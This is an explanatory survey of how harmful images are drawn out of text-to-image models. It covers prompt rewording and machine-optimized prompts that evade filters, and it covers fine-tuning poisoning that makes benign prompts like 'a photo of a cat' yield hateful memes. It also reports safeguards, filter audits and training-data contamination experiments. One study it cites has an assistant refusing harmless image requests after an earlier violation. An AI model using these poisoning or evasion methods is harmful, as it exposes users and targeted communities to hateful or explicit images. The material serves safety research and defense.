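# Proactive and passive elicitation of harmful images from generative models

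## Two ways a harmful image can come about

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. People have made billions of images with models such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and OpenAI's ChatGPT Images. Some of these images are harmful, such as pornography, depictions of mutilation, or propaganda against a religious or ethnic group. Researchers have mostly studied how users with bad intentions get models to produce them.

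In the familiar case, a user wants a hateful picture, suspects that a plain request will fail, and rewords it until the model produces one. In the less familiar case, a user types "a photo of a cat", wanting a picture of a cat, and gets an antisemitic caricature because somebody else tampered with the model before the user opened it. Both cases could produce the same caricature.

The terms "passive" and "proactive" come from *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2023). Wu and colleagues presented a later version at the USENIX Security Symposium, a computer security conference, in August 2025. They call rewording prompts passive because it only "unlocks" behavior that the model already learned from its training data, and they call their own attack proactive. Passive elicitation means getting harmful images from an unmodified model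 through the wording of the prompt. Proactive elicitation means altering a model in advance so that it produces harmful images in response to innocent prompts. A passive attacker may still work very hard on the prompt, since "passive" means only that the attacker leaves the model unchanged.

A benign prompt, such as the request for a cat, has no harmful wording or intent. The targeted prompt is the benign prompt that an attacker has tied to a harmful image.

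### From words to a picture

Stable Diffusion, the model in which Wu and colleagues planted their images, belongs to a family known as diffusion models. It makes a picture in stages. The program first draws a block of random numbers, pure noise, which stands for a compressed picture with nothing in it yet. A text encoder (in Stable Diffusion, a network by the name of CLIP) converts the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the prompt means. A denoising network then removes a little of the noise at a time, over many steps, and at every step the embedding steers what emerges. Finally an image decoder expands the compressed result into a full picture. In symbols, with *p* for the prompt, *z* for the starting noise and *T* for the number of steps:

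image = Decoder( Denoiser( *z*, Encoder(*p*), *T* → 0 ) )

The prompt affects the image only through its embedding, so changing how the network responds to that embedding changes the image even if the prompt stays the same. Each run also starts from new random noise, so the same prompt gives a different image every time. One image is therefore weak evidence about a model, and Wu and colleagues generated 100 for each prompt they tested.

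Diffusion is no longer the only design for image generators. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, describe a shift toward multimodal large language models, which both handle language and generate images, and which cope better with abstract or indirect requests. Passive elicitation also works on these newer systems, which produced unsafe images more often than diffusion models did in Leng and colleagues' tests. There is less evidence that proactive elicitation carries over, because Wu and colleagues altered only versions of Stable Diffusion. They expect closed diffusion models to be vulnerable too, since those also turn text into an embedding that guides the image, but they could not test this on models that outsiders cannot retrain.

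### Where the safeguards sit

Developers can intervene before a model exists, while it generates an image, or afterward. The earliest intervention is to filter unsafe images out of the training data. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, recount that LAION-5B, a set of web images used to train several versions of Stable Diffusion, was found to contain hateful material and child sexual abuse material. A cleaned version was released too late for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is still widely used. Filtering the data after a model has been trained means retraining the model, which for Stable Diffusion takes more than 150,000 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor, according to *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025). Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*,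 also found that some unsafe output remained even after they had removed every training image that any of four classifiers flagged.

The next safeguard is the prompt filter, a check on the request before the program makes an image. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) sets out the common form. The service keeps a list of prompts that express unsafe concepts, converts the incoming prompt and the listed ones into embeddings, and compares them:

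discard *p* if distance( Encoder(*p*), Encoder(*p\**) ) < *τ* for any listed prompt *p\**; otherwise allow it

Here *τ* is a threshold that the service owner sets. The service owner is the person or company that offers image generation to users, often with a model obtained from others. A threshold that blocks too much stops innocent requests, and one that blocks too little lets reworded harmful requests through. In both cases, the filter checks only the request.

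An image checker is a classifier that inspects the finished picture, and the open release of Stable Diffusion includes one. Developers can also steer the denoising away from unsafe content, or fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) so that it no longer produces certain things. Filters and checkers that sit outside the model protect only people who use it through a service. As Giakoumoglou and colleagues point out, anyone who downloads an open model can run it on their own machine and switch off the filters and checkers.

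A large commercial service stacks several of these layers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, the company filters its training data, and a language model then checks each request against policy and refuses some of them outright. A separate safety model examines the text and any uploaded pictures, and examines the finished image again before the user sees it. (The company's OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a card for a successor, ChatGPT Images 2.6.)

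OpenAI tested the model and its safeguards together, using prompts designed to break its rules. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced an unsafe picture that would have reached the user. These shares vary a good deal by subject. For sexual prompts, only 10.4% led to a harmless picture and the safeguards blocked 89.1%, so most of the protection there came from the safeguards rather than the model itself.

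These are good figures for passive elicitation, which is what hostile prompts test. They don't measure proactive elicitation, because OpenAI trained the model itself and the test included no innocent prompts with a planted harmful response.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

To plant such a response, an attacker has to interfere with how the model learns. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a poisoning attack as an adversary's interference with a model during training, for instance by inserting malicious training data. Data poisoning means adding chosen examples to a model's training data so that it learns a behavior the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues did this by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on a handful of hateful images, each paired with an ordinary caption, and the model learned to produce the hateful images in response to the ordinary captions.

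Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. NIST traces the idea to 2017, when researchers added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and changed the labels on those images. The classifier then worked normally except on pictures that contained the patch, to which it assigned the label the researchers had chosen.

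In a text-to-image model, the trigger is part of the prompt and can steer the picture toward harmful or unintended content, as *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes. *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022), an early demonstration, showed that nearly any character or word can serve as the trigger, including letters from other alphabets that look identical to Latin ones on screen. The planted response can replace the requested picture entirely or change one attribute, such as its style.

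Ordinary users do not type triggers of that sort. According to NIST's glossary, the trigger for a trojan, a term it accepts as a near synonym for a backdoor pattern, must be rare in normal use so that the planted behavior doesn't disrupt the system's ordinary work or make users suspicious.

Wu and colleagues reverse this requirement. Their trigger is an ordinary phrase that people type for their own reasons, so nobody has to slip anything into the prompt. They advise the imagined attacker to pick a phrase that the intended victims are likely to use. The planted image also appeared when they asked for the same animal in slightly different words, so the trigger is closer to a meaning than to an exact string. But the attacker loses the protection of a rare trigger, because any tester who happens to ask for a cat will see the planted image.

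Whether to call this a backdoor is partly a matter of taste, and Wu and colleagues use the term inconsistently. In their paper, they treat backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning that needs an extra trigger in the prompt, and they distinguish their own attack on that basis. In their conference slides, however, they describe a service builder who downloads the altered model "without knowing about the backdoor". The broader usage is more convenient, and under it the response to "a photo of a cat" is a backdoor and the everyday phrase is its trigger.

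### Four combinations of model and prompt

The cases differ in whether someone altered the model to plant a response and whether someone chose the prompt to get a harmful image.

| | Benign prompt | Prompt chosen by an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Unmodified model** | **Accidental failure.** Nobody intends harm. The fault lies in what the model learned and in safeguards that let the picture through. | **Passive elicitation.** The person who writes the prompt intends harm. They exploit what the model learned and gaps in the filters. |
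| **Altered model** | **Proactive elicitation.** The person who altered the model intends harm; the user does not. The fault lies in the model itself and in the lack of checks on where it came from. | **Classic backdoor.** The person who altered the model intends harm. The fault lies in the model, but the harm waits until someone slips the secret trigger into a prompt. |

Accidental failure is the easiest of these to overlook. Leng and colleagues note that ambiguous or negatively phrased prompts can produce a harmful image even when the user means no harm. *ART* (2024), the best-known attempt to study such failures systematically, describes an automated search. A language model writes a prompt, the image model draws it, a second model that can interpret images suggests how to bring the result closer to some harmful theme, and the cycle repeats. At the end, automated detectors look for safe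 prompts that produced unsafe images. The search succeeded 56%, 58% and 63% of the time against three popular open models.

Those rates come from an automated search for harmful images, so they don't show how often ordinary users encounter them. "Safe" here means only that the text detectors did not flag the prompt, which may still be harmful. The same work nevertheless illustrates a problem common to every case in the left-hand column of the table, which is that a prompt filter has very little to detect when the prompt contains nothing harmful.

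In passive elicitation, the user clearly intends to get the harmful image, and responsibility is shared among the user, the developer who trained a model that could produce it, and any service owner who failed to stop it. Some models in circulation do not fit neatly into the upper row of the table. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested two community versions of Stable Diffusion whose makers had fine-tuned them and openly advertised that they could produce explicit content. Although these models were altered, the change is not hidden and the user still has to ask for the content. They belong with passive elicitation because only proactive elicitation involves a planted response that the user does not know about.

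Proactive elicitation needs a route from the attacker to the victim. In the scenario Wu and colleagues describe, the attacker alters a model and uploads it to a public repository. A service owner downloads it to avoid the cost of training one from scratch and builds a product on it, and a user of that product types the targeted prompt. Alternatively, the service owner hires an outside firm to train the model, and that firm is the attacker. In both cases the service owner is also a victim, since its reputation is at risk, but it is the only party in a position to examine the model before the public uses it.

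With a classic backdoor, the attacker has to do more at the moment of use. They must either type the trigger themselves, in which case the harm depends on what they do with the image, or get someone else to paste it into a prompt. This makes the backdoor easier to keep secret but harder to use against strangers.

### Images that nearly everyone finds unsafe, and images that harm a particular community

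So far, "harmful" has covered very different kinds of images. Most people will agree that a picture of sexual violence or a mutilated body is unsafe for general viewing. Wu and colleagues call such images universally unsafe. A hateful meme, by contrast, may be a crude cartoon that means nothing to most viewers but a great deal to the people it attacks. Someone who at first sees nothing wrong with it may be offended on learning what it stands for.

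To measure how far people agree on such judgments, Giakoumoglou and colleagues had eight annotators rate 1,500 generated images, with at least four ratings per image. They computed Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.85 for both sexual content and violence, but 0.61 for hate speech and 0.62 for harmful stereotypes. The annotators disagreed, for example, about an image of a rally full of British flags, which only some took as a sign of exclusion. All eight shared a Greek cultural background, so a more mixed group might well have disagreed more.

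Automated checkers show a much wider gap. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 68.6% of the images that the annotators judged violent, and Amazon's Rekognition flagged 63.4%. For images judged hateful, the rates were 4.3% and 6.8%. Google's safety model ShieldGemma caught 56.0% of the hateful images, but fewer than a quarter of the images it flagged were hateful.

This is partly because neither OpenAI's service nor ShieldGemma had a category for hate speech in images, so Giakoumoglou and colleagues had to use the highest score in any other category. Hateful images would still get through on a service that relies on one of these checkers. Universally unsafe images can get through too, and OpenAI's service flagged only 30.4% of the sexual ones.

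Safety classifiers perform even worse on hateful memes, according to Wu and colleagues. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker classifies Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that has become a hateful meme, as safe. Another classifier is more than 90% accurate across five categories of unsafe image but 44.19% accurate on hateful memes.

This is why Wu and colleagues built their study around memes, although they also got the model to return nude figures for the cat prompt. An image checker might stop a nude, but a meme it does not recognize will reach the user. The attacker can also choose the phrase so that the meme reaches members of the group it attacks. In their example, a Jewish user asks for a photo of a kippah, the traditional head covering, and gets an antisemitic caricature. They did not test that pairing because they feared someone would use it, and instead tied their memes to prompts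 about cats, dogs and cartoon characters.

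## How prompts draw harmful images out of an unmodified model

Passive elicitation works because a text-to-image model has learned to draw things its owner doesn't want it to show. Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025) point out in *SafeText* that even a model trained only on harmless pictures can combine harmless parts into harmful images. For example, a model that can draw a person, a kitchen knife and red paint can already draw most of the elements of a violent scene.

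Prompts can also draw harmful images out of an unmodified model because a prompt filter and an image model process the same text differently. The filter looks for known bad words or prompts, or scores how harmful a text seems, while the image model generates a picture from the meaning of the whole text. Some texts therefore pass the filter and still produce a harmful picture, and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

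On a service with both a prompt filter and an image checker, a harmful picture reaches the user only if both of them miss it:

P(harm reaches user) = P(filter passes the prompt) × P(model draws harm, if the prompt passed) × P(checker misses it, if the model drew harm)

Most published rates cover only part of this product. Tests of open models with the safeguards switched off measure only the middle term. Counts of a commercial system's refusals show how often something stopped a request, but not how harmful the remaining images were. OpenAI's figure of 1.09%, from its own test of ChatGPT Images 2.5, covers every term.

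### What the prompts look like

The simplest harmful prompt is a plain request. Hu and colleagues collected such prompts from websites where people share them, and made more by running captioning software on pornographic images. A plain request works when there is no filter or the filter does not cover the subject.

Rewording keeps the meaning of a request and drops the words that a filter would catch. The writer may use slang, describe a scene indirectly or switch to another language. The results depend on how well the image model handles language. Leng and colleagues tested this on seven open models with the external safeguards off. They collected 1,184 harmful prompts, generated ten images per prompt on each model, and used OpenAI's moderation service to label the 82,880 images.

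For 30 of these prompts, Leng and colleagues also wrote longer versions with the same meaning. On the longer versions, two releases of Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced unsafe images 28.0% and 20.0% of the time, and the five multimodal language models did so between 30.0% and 61.3% of the time. When the researchers translated the long prompts into Chinese, neither release of Stable Diffusion produced unsafe images, while three of the multimodal models still did so between 18% and 24% of the time.

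Stable Diffusion's lower rates of harmful images don't show that it is safer, because it often fails to draw what the prompt describes. Leng and colleagues took 50 complicated prompts from the message board 4chan and made a clean copy of each by replacing the offensive words. The two releases of Stable Diffusion produced garbled pictures for 80.0% and 66.0% of the offensive prompts and for nearly as many of the clean ones, while no multimodal model did so for more than 4.5% of the offensive prompts. The moderation service labeled almost all the garbled pictures safe. Poor language ability therefore prevents some harmful images by accident, and this protection disappears as models improve.

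Software can also search for a prompt that gets past the safeguards. Hu and colleagues describe attacks that start from a blocked prompt and change it until the model draws what the original described. The result may be a fluent sentence or a string that makes no sense to a person. Either way, its embedding stays close to that of the original prompt, but it no longer contains the words a filter looks for. Some of these attacks send many versions to the target model and adjust them based on its responses. Others search using a separate text encoder that the attacker already has, and assume that the two encoders represent text similarly.

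### How often harmful prompts succeed on open models

In an early study, *Unsafe Diffusion*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023) ran three sets of harmful prompts through four open models, one of them a replica of OpenAI's DALL·E 2. Averaged over the models, 15.83%, 27.72% and 50.56% of the images from the three sets were unsafe, compared with 0.50% for a set of harmless captions. The models were the same throughout, so the threefold spread among the harmful sets comes from the prompts, and a model's "unsafe rate" means little without the prompts used to measure it.

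In an October 2026 study, Giakoumoglou and colleagues had a language model rewrite captions from a collection of news photographs, turning each into a sexual, violent, stereotyping, self-harming or hateful scene. The language model was openly available and small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. The prompts were plain harmful requests produced in bulk. The researchers did not probe the image models for weaknesses or search for wording that would evade a filter.

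The researchers ran the prompts on five open models with the external filters off. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev were standard releases, while AbsoluteReality and Juggernaut-XL were community versions whose makers advertise explicit content. People rated 250 images for each kind of prompt, 50 from each model, as safe or as mildly, moderately or extremely harmful.

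| Prompts aimed at | Images rated unsafe | Rated moderate or extreme | Lowest and highest model (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 89.2% | 85.2% | SDXL 74%, Stable Diffusion 3.5 98% |
| Sexual content | 47.6% | 38.4% | SDXL 32%, FLUX.1-dev 66% |
| Hate speech | 46.0% | 27.6% | SDXL 28%, Stable Diffusion 3.5 70% |
| Harmful stereotypes | 43.6% | 32.0% | SDXL 34%, Stable Diffusion 3.5 66% |
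| Self-harm | 34.5% | 22.9% | AbsoluteReality 4%, FLUX.1-dev 60% |

As a control, the raters also judged images generated from the original captions and found more than 96% of them safe in every category. The headline rates include images that the raters called only mildly harmful. Excluding these lowers the hate speech rate by more than a third but barely changes the violence rate. The self-harm rate understates the danger, since 71.9% of the images from self-harm prompts contained violence, even where the raters did not see self-harm.

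On sexual prompts, the raters judged 66% of FLUX.1-dev's images unsafe, compared with 54% for AbsoluteReality and 50% for Juggernaut-XL, both community versions. But when Giakoumoglou and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation service on the full set of images, it flagged more of AbsoluteReality's images on these prompts (45.8%) than FLUX.1-dev's (10.4%). The human ratings cover only 50 images per model, but the service missed most of the images that people judged sexual, so it is a poor basis for ranking models.

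Harmful images were often less convincing as photographs than safe ones. The raters called 63.3% of FLUX.1-dev's safe images clearly realistic, but only 30.9% of its harmful ones. The share of harmful images rated clearly realistic was 11.1% for Juggernaut-XL and 1.7% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which produced hateful scenes most often. Realism matters most when someone wants to pass an image off as evidence of an event. Giakoumoglou and colleagues note that an image can damage a reputation or reinforce a stereotype without looking like a photograph.

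### Commercial systems

Commercial systems with their safeguards running stop many more requests, though some stop more than others. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rated the safety of two image generators on a scale from 0 to 100%. On standard harmful prompts, Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 60.00% and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 scored 47.94%. On prompts designed to get around safeguards, Nano Banana Pro fell to 54.00% and Seedream to 19.67%.

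Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to how each system handles a harmful request. Nano Banana Pro tends to produce a milder picture than requested, so a prompt that gets past one check may still produce something harmless. Seedream either refuses or complies, and once a prompt passes its coarse filter, little else reduces the harm. These scores can't be compared with OpenAI's 1.09%, because the two teams used different prompts and OpenAI was testing its own product.

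*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied image editing, in which the user uploads a picture and describes a change. The researchers paired each of 660 pictures, half of them harmful, with the same nine instructions. Three were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness; three asked the system to hide sensitive content; and three asked it to make the picture more harmful. They sent all 5,940 pairs to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen editor.

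Gemini refused 87.1% of the harmful instructions and the OpenAI model refused 81.6%. When the instruction was neutral and only the uploaded picture was harmful, they refused 24.2% and 22.4%, respectively. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is open to debate whether a service should refuse to brighten a violent photograph, since the harm is already in the picture.

Gemini allowed 13.1% of harmful instructions when they were paired with harmless pictures and 12.7% when they were paired with harmful ones, so the picture made almost no difference. The OpenAI model refused one harmful instruction every time and allowed another on a third of the pictures, although OpenAI's moderation service gave the two texts identical scores. Yang and colleagues suspect that a single word triggered the refusals. If so, a user could change the outcome by choosing a different word.

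Qwen refused none of the 5,940 requests when run on the researchers' own computers. Alibaba's online service, which uses the same underlying model, blocked 6.8% of them, so the protection is in the service. Yang and colleagues recorded whether each system allowed or blocked a request but did not judge the resulting images, so some of the allowed edits may have been harmless. The Gemini and OpenAI models they tested also predate those companies' newest image generators.

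Commercial systems also differ in which people they will depict. NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, asked three image generators for fake photographs of five politicians with the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, SpaceDaily reported in February 2026. Grok Imagine, from Elon Musk's xAI, produced all five. Gemini declined to show Donald Trump with Epstein but made realistic pictures of some of the others. Five requests are too few to estimate a rate, but the ones that succeeded named real people without any disguise.

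### Prompt filters and rewriting

Companies decide what their prompt filters block, and users rarely see those decisions. *T2I Content Moderation 2024*, an audit of requests for images of political figures, found that three services had different policies. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, blocked prompts. OpenAI blocked some prompts and removed the names of elected officials from others before generating an image. StarryAI did neither.

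Stability AI blocked almost every request for a picture of the US presidential candidates from two weeks before the election until two weeks after it. The auditors saw no clear change in the company's stated policy. Almost no prompt failed in every week of the study. A person whose request fails may only have to wait or try another service.

Rewriting a request is a less restrictive alternative to refusing it. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes a measure that turns requests for scenes of election interference into cartoon-like illustrations, which viewers are less likely to mistake for documentary evidence. This still allows satire and commentary, but it would do little against hateful memes, which are often already cartoons.

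Stricter filtering also stops harmless requests. Yang and colleagues found that Gemini refused about 11% of harmless edits to safe pictures on sensitive themes such as violence, compared with 3.6% of edits to ordinary photographs. For the OpenAI model, the rates were about 7% and 0.7%.

A filter that takes account of earlier requests can be stricter still. *The Violation State* (2026) tested a chat assistant with harmless image requests made after an earlier request in the same chat had broken its content policy. The assistant refused 116 of 120, including all 30 requests for a picture of a coffee cup. It refused none of 40 in fresh chats. It wrote code when asked in both kinds of chat, so the block applied only to images. A rule like this slows down someone who keeps rewording a bad request, unless they open a new chat.

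### Changing the model

Other defenses change how the model generates images, so that a harmful prompt that passes the filter no longer produces a harmful picture. Erased Stable Diffusion fine-tunes the denoising network to treat a prompt containing an unwanted concept as though there were no prompt. SafeGen trains the network to produce mosaics in response to sexual prompts. Safe Latent Diffusion leaves the network unchanged and steers each image away from harmful content during denoising.

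Hu and colleagues argue that such methods also spoil innocent pictures, because the same network draws everything. Their own method, SafeText, retrains only the text encoder. They want the new encoder to move the embeddings of unsafe prompts far from their old positions and to keep those of safe prompts where they were. With *τ* for the original encoder and *τ*ₛ for the new one, the training minimizes:

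average distance( *τ*ₛ(*p*), *τ*(*p*) ) over safe prompts − *λ* × average distance( *τ*ₛ(*p*), *τ*(*p*) ) over unsafe prompts

The number *λ* balances the two aims. For safe prompts, the distance depends on both the direction and the length of the embedding, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. For unsafe prompts, it depends only on direction. An experiment by Hu and colleagues supports this choice. Rotating the embeddings of sexual prompts by a fixed amount removed 99.3% of the nudity from the pictures, while a change of the same size that only lengthened the embeddings removed 35.7%.

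They compared SafeText with six other defenses on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured effectiveness by counting exposed body parts with a nudity detector before and after applying each defense. They measured side effects with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which usually compares generated images with real ones. Here it compares each altered model's images for safe prompts with the original model's, and lower scores mean the two sets are more alike. The ranges below cover four sets of ordinary harmful prompts, three automated attacks and three sets of safe prompts.

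| Defense | Nudity removed, ordinary harmful prompts | Nudity removed, machine-optimized prompts | FID on safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on filtered data (Stable Diffusion 2.1) | 64–78% | 55–79% | 60–74 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 60–74% | 60–67% | 53–66 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 80–87% | 68–85% | 47–56 |
| MACE (removes concepts from the denoising network) | 89–91% | 87–96% | 54–74 |
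| SafeGen | 89–98% | 95–99% | 55–67 |
| AdvUnlearn (retrains the text encoder) | 89–97% | 93–100% | 49–84 |
| SafeText | 99% | 98–100% | 28–32 |

SafeText has the best result in every column, and it still removed more than 90% of the nudity on five other models. FID here measures how much a defense changes the original model's pictures, so a model that produces different but equally good pictures gets a poor score. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is a separate release, so its pictures would differ from those of version 1.4 in any case.

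The test also covered only sexual content. A detector can count exposed body parts, but hateful images have nothing comparable to count, and people disagree more about which hateful prompts to label unsafe in the training set. The test also didn't include the kind of multimodal language model that handles indirect wording best.

Hu and colleagues tested SafeText against three existing attacks at their default settings, and only one tailored its prompts to the defended model. They leave the design of stronger attacks to future work. On an open model, an attacker who has the original text encoder can more easily put it back, because SafeText doesn't change the denoising network.

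### Checking the finished image

An image checker can catch harm that the prompt concealed, because it examines the image itself. But early checkers were weak. Qu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's built-in checker caught about half of the unsafe images (a recall of 0.52).

OpenAI's moderation service, one of the more recent checkers that Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested, caught only 14.9% of the images that people judged to show self-harm. It missed so many because the researchers counted an image as flagged only if it scored above 0.5. The service was still good at ranking images. Its area under the ROC curve, which is 1 when every harmful image scores above every harmless one and 0.5 when the order is no better than chance, was 0.95 for self-harm and 0.92 for sexual content. A service owner could lower the threshold to catch more harmful images, but would also get more false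 alarms.

The same service scored 0.49 on hate speech and 0.47 on stereotypes, so no threshold would help. Amazon's Rekognition caught none of the stereotyping images, and Google's ShieldGemma caught 31.7%. Some hateful images carried their message in written words, which image generators often misspell or distort. Giakoumoglou and colleagues suspect that these errors caused the checkers to miss part of the meaning.

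Yang and colleagues saw a similar divide in the commercial editors. In the sexual category, the OpenAI model allowed 60.4% of edits to harmless pictures and 14.8% of edits to harmful ones, so it clearly took the uploaded picture into account. In the hate category, it allowed 65.9% of edits to harmless pictures and 68.1% of edits to harmful ones. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the long history of nudity detection and to hatred depending more on context than on anything visible in a single picture.

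### What the service owner can observe

When someone elicits a harmful image through wording, the service receives the prompt that produced it. Its owner can read the prompt, run it again and add it to the filter's list. A plain request is easy to recognize afterward, even if the filter missed it, but a reworded one may look innocent until someone compares it with the image. Machine-optimized text may look suspicious because no ordinary user would type it.

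Repeated requests are a second clue. An attack that adjusts its text according to the model's responses has to send many similar requests, and the filter will probably refuse several of them. But if the attack searches for a working prompt on another encoder, it may send only the finished prompt, leaving no series of failed requests to notice.

A service owner who can see requests and the accounts that made them can warn or suspend an account and look through its other requests. In the last week of December 2025, researchers at the nonprofit AI Forensics collected 20,000 images that Grok had made in reply to users of the social network X. According to AI Forensics' *Flash Report*, 8,500 accounts had asked for the images, and the researchers could read the requests. When people run an open model on their own computers, as Giakoumoglou and colleagues assume an attacker would, no service owner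 sees their prompts or repeated attempts.

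## Unsafe training data and the prompts it affects

Unsafe training images are an obvious possible cause of unsafe outputs, because prompts draw on what a model learned in training. *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023) sampled 700,000 training images for each of four models and estimated that between 3.46% and 5.80% of each sample was unsafe. Models with a higher share of unsafe training images did not reliably produce more unsafe images. DALL·E mini, for example, had the lowest share of hateful training images but produced the most hateful images. The models also differed in design and in how well they interpreted prompts, and either difference could have hidden an effect of the training data.

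Friedrich and colleagues removed those differences in an experiment they first published in May 2026. They trained the same model from scratch on seven sets of images that differed only in size and in the share of unsafe images.

### One model, seven training sets

The model was PRX, a close relative of the diffusion models described earlier. Its training set was 7.94 million captioned images from three public collections. Other image generators, such as FLUX and Midjourney, had made these images. LlavaGuard, a classifier that checks images against nine categories of harm, flagged 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe.

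One training set was this collection unchanged, and another was the same collection without the flagged images. For two more, the researchers added copies of the flagged images until these made up 5% and 9.6% of the set. The other three sets were smaller. All seven models trained for the same number of steps, each processing about 25.6 million images, counting repeats.

Each model then generated one image for each of 10,000 prompts. 1,000 were safe, and the other 9,000 were adversarial, meant to produce unsafe images, with 1,000 for each of LlavaGuard's nine categories. Many came from sites such as Civitai, where people share image models and prompts. LlavaGuard classified the images, followed by three other classifiers.

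| Training set | Images | Unsafe share | Unsafe output, all prompts | Adversarial prompts | Safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged images removed | 7.9 million | 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| Original collection | 7.9 million | 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| Flagged images repeated | 8.2 million | 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| Flagged images repeated more often | 8.6 million | 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |
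| Random sample | 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% | 23.8% | 0.6% |
| Small random sample | 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 26.0% | 1.4% |
| Sample with all 96,000 flagged images | 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% | 29.0% | 1.5% |

Unsafe output rose with the share of unsafe training images, but the increase soon flattened. Raising the share from 0 to 1.2% added 4 percentage points to the rate of unsafe output, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than 1. A developer with a heavily contaminated set therefore has to remove most of the unsafe images, since removing half would lower the rate only slightly. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality, as FID stayed between 26.3 and 28.1 across the seven models, with no trend.

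### Proportion and count

Collections with a higher proportion of unsafe images usually also contain more of them, so an ordinary comparison can't show whether the proportion or the number matters. Friedrich and colleagues separated the two by holding each fixed in turn.

The original collection and the last set in the table contain the same 96,000 unsafe images, but the original has 7.9 million images in total and the last set has 1 million. The model trained on the original collection produced unsafe images 20.6% of the time, and the model trained on the smaller set did so 26.2% of the time. When the researchers instead cut the collection to 1 million images and kept the unsafe share at 1.2%, the number of unsafe training images fell to about 12,000, but the model's unsafe rate did not change significantly. The rate did rise at 100,000 images, which they attribute to the lack of variety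 in so small a set.

Every model trained for the same number of steps, so a model with a smaller training set saw each image more often. The one trained on 1 million images saw each of the 96,000 unsafe ones about 26 times, compared with about 3 times for the model trained on the full collection. Repetition, rather than the proportion of unsafe images, could therefore explain the difference in unsafe rates. To check, the researchers trained another model for twice as long on a set with 0.6% unsafe images. It saw each unsafe image twice as often, but the unsafe rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. Doubling the share of unsafe images to 1.2% without the extra training added 1.6 points. The check supports proportion as the cause, but it rests on a single training run.

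### What ordinary users see

With the safe prompts, by contrast, the number of unsafe pictures did not rise with contamination. Each model produced between 5 and 15 unsafe pictures out of 1,000, and the two models trained on 9.6% unsafe images had the lowest and highest counts. These counts are consistent with a constant rate of 1%, at which chance alone would usually produce between about 4 and 16 unsafe pictures per thousand. Friedrich and colleagues attribute most of the 1% to classifier error.

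Other tests of unmodified models also found low rates. In *Unsafe Diffusion*, the four models produced unsafe pictures for 0.27% to 0.73% of ordinary photo captions. Some of these were false alarms, but a caption about a teddy bear asleep on a woman's chest led Stable Diffusion to draw sexually explicit pictures. *InGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, tested five current open models. Benign prompts led to risky pictures at most 3.20% of the time in any category, compared with 21.6% to 94.0% for risky prompts. Some of the benign prompts were deliberately borderline, and the definition of risk included copyrighted cartoon characters, so the rate for ordinary requests is probably lower.

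Individual prompts can fail often even when the average failure rate is low. *ART* searched automatically for such cases and found safe prompts that produced sexual images even with Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had filtered such images out of the training data.

### Why scattered unsafe images stay out of sight

The likely reason is that unsafe training images usually come with captions that describe them. During training, a model learns which images go with which text, so a violent image with a violent caption changes how the model responds to violent text. The embedding of "a photo of a cat" is far from that of the violent caption, so the model's response to the cat prompt stays much the same. Friedrich and colleagues did not test the role of captions directly, but this explanation fits their results.

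It also shows why an owner could overlook the contamination. The overall share of unsafe pictures depends on what people ask for:

unsafe share = (share of adversarial prompts × unsafe rate on them) + (share of safe prompts × unsafe rate on them)

Suppose that 1 request in 100 is adversarial and that safe prompts produce unsafe images 1% of the time. With the unsafe rates from the table, 1.17% of all images would be unsafe from the model trained on no flagged images, and 1.28% from the model trained on 9.6% unsafe images. A service owner looking at a random sample of output would hardly notice the difference, but someone trying to get unsafe images would succeed about 60% more often with the second model.

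Scattered unsafe images therefore make passive elicitation easier but don't affect benign prompts. To make a benign prompt return a harmful image, an attacker has to break the usual link between images and captions, as Wu and colleagues did by giving hateful images ordinary captions. The two cases may also depend differently on the size of the dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that a targeted attack on a language model needs about the same number of examples however much clean data surrounds them. The effect of scattered unsafe images depends instead on their proportion of the training data.

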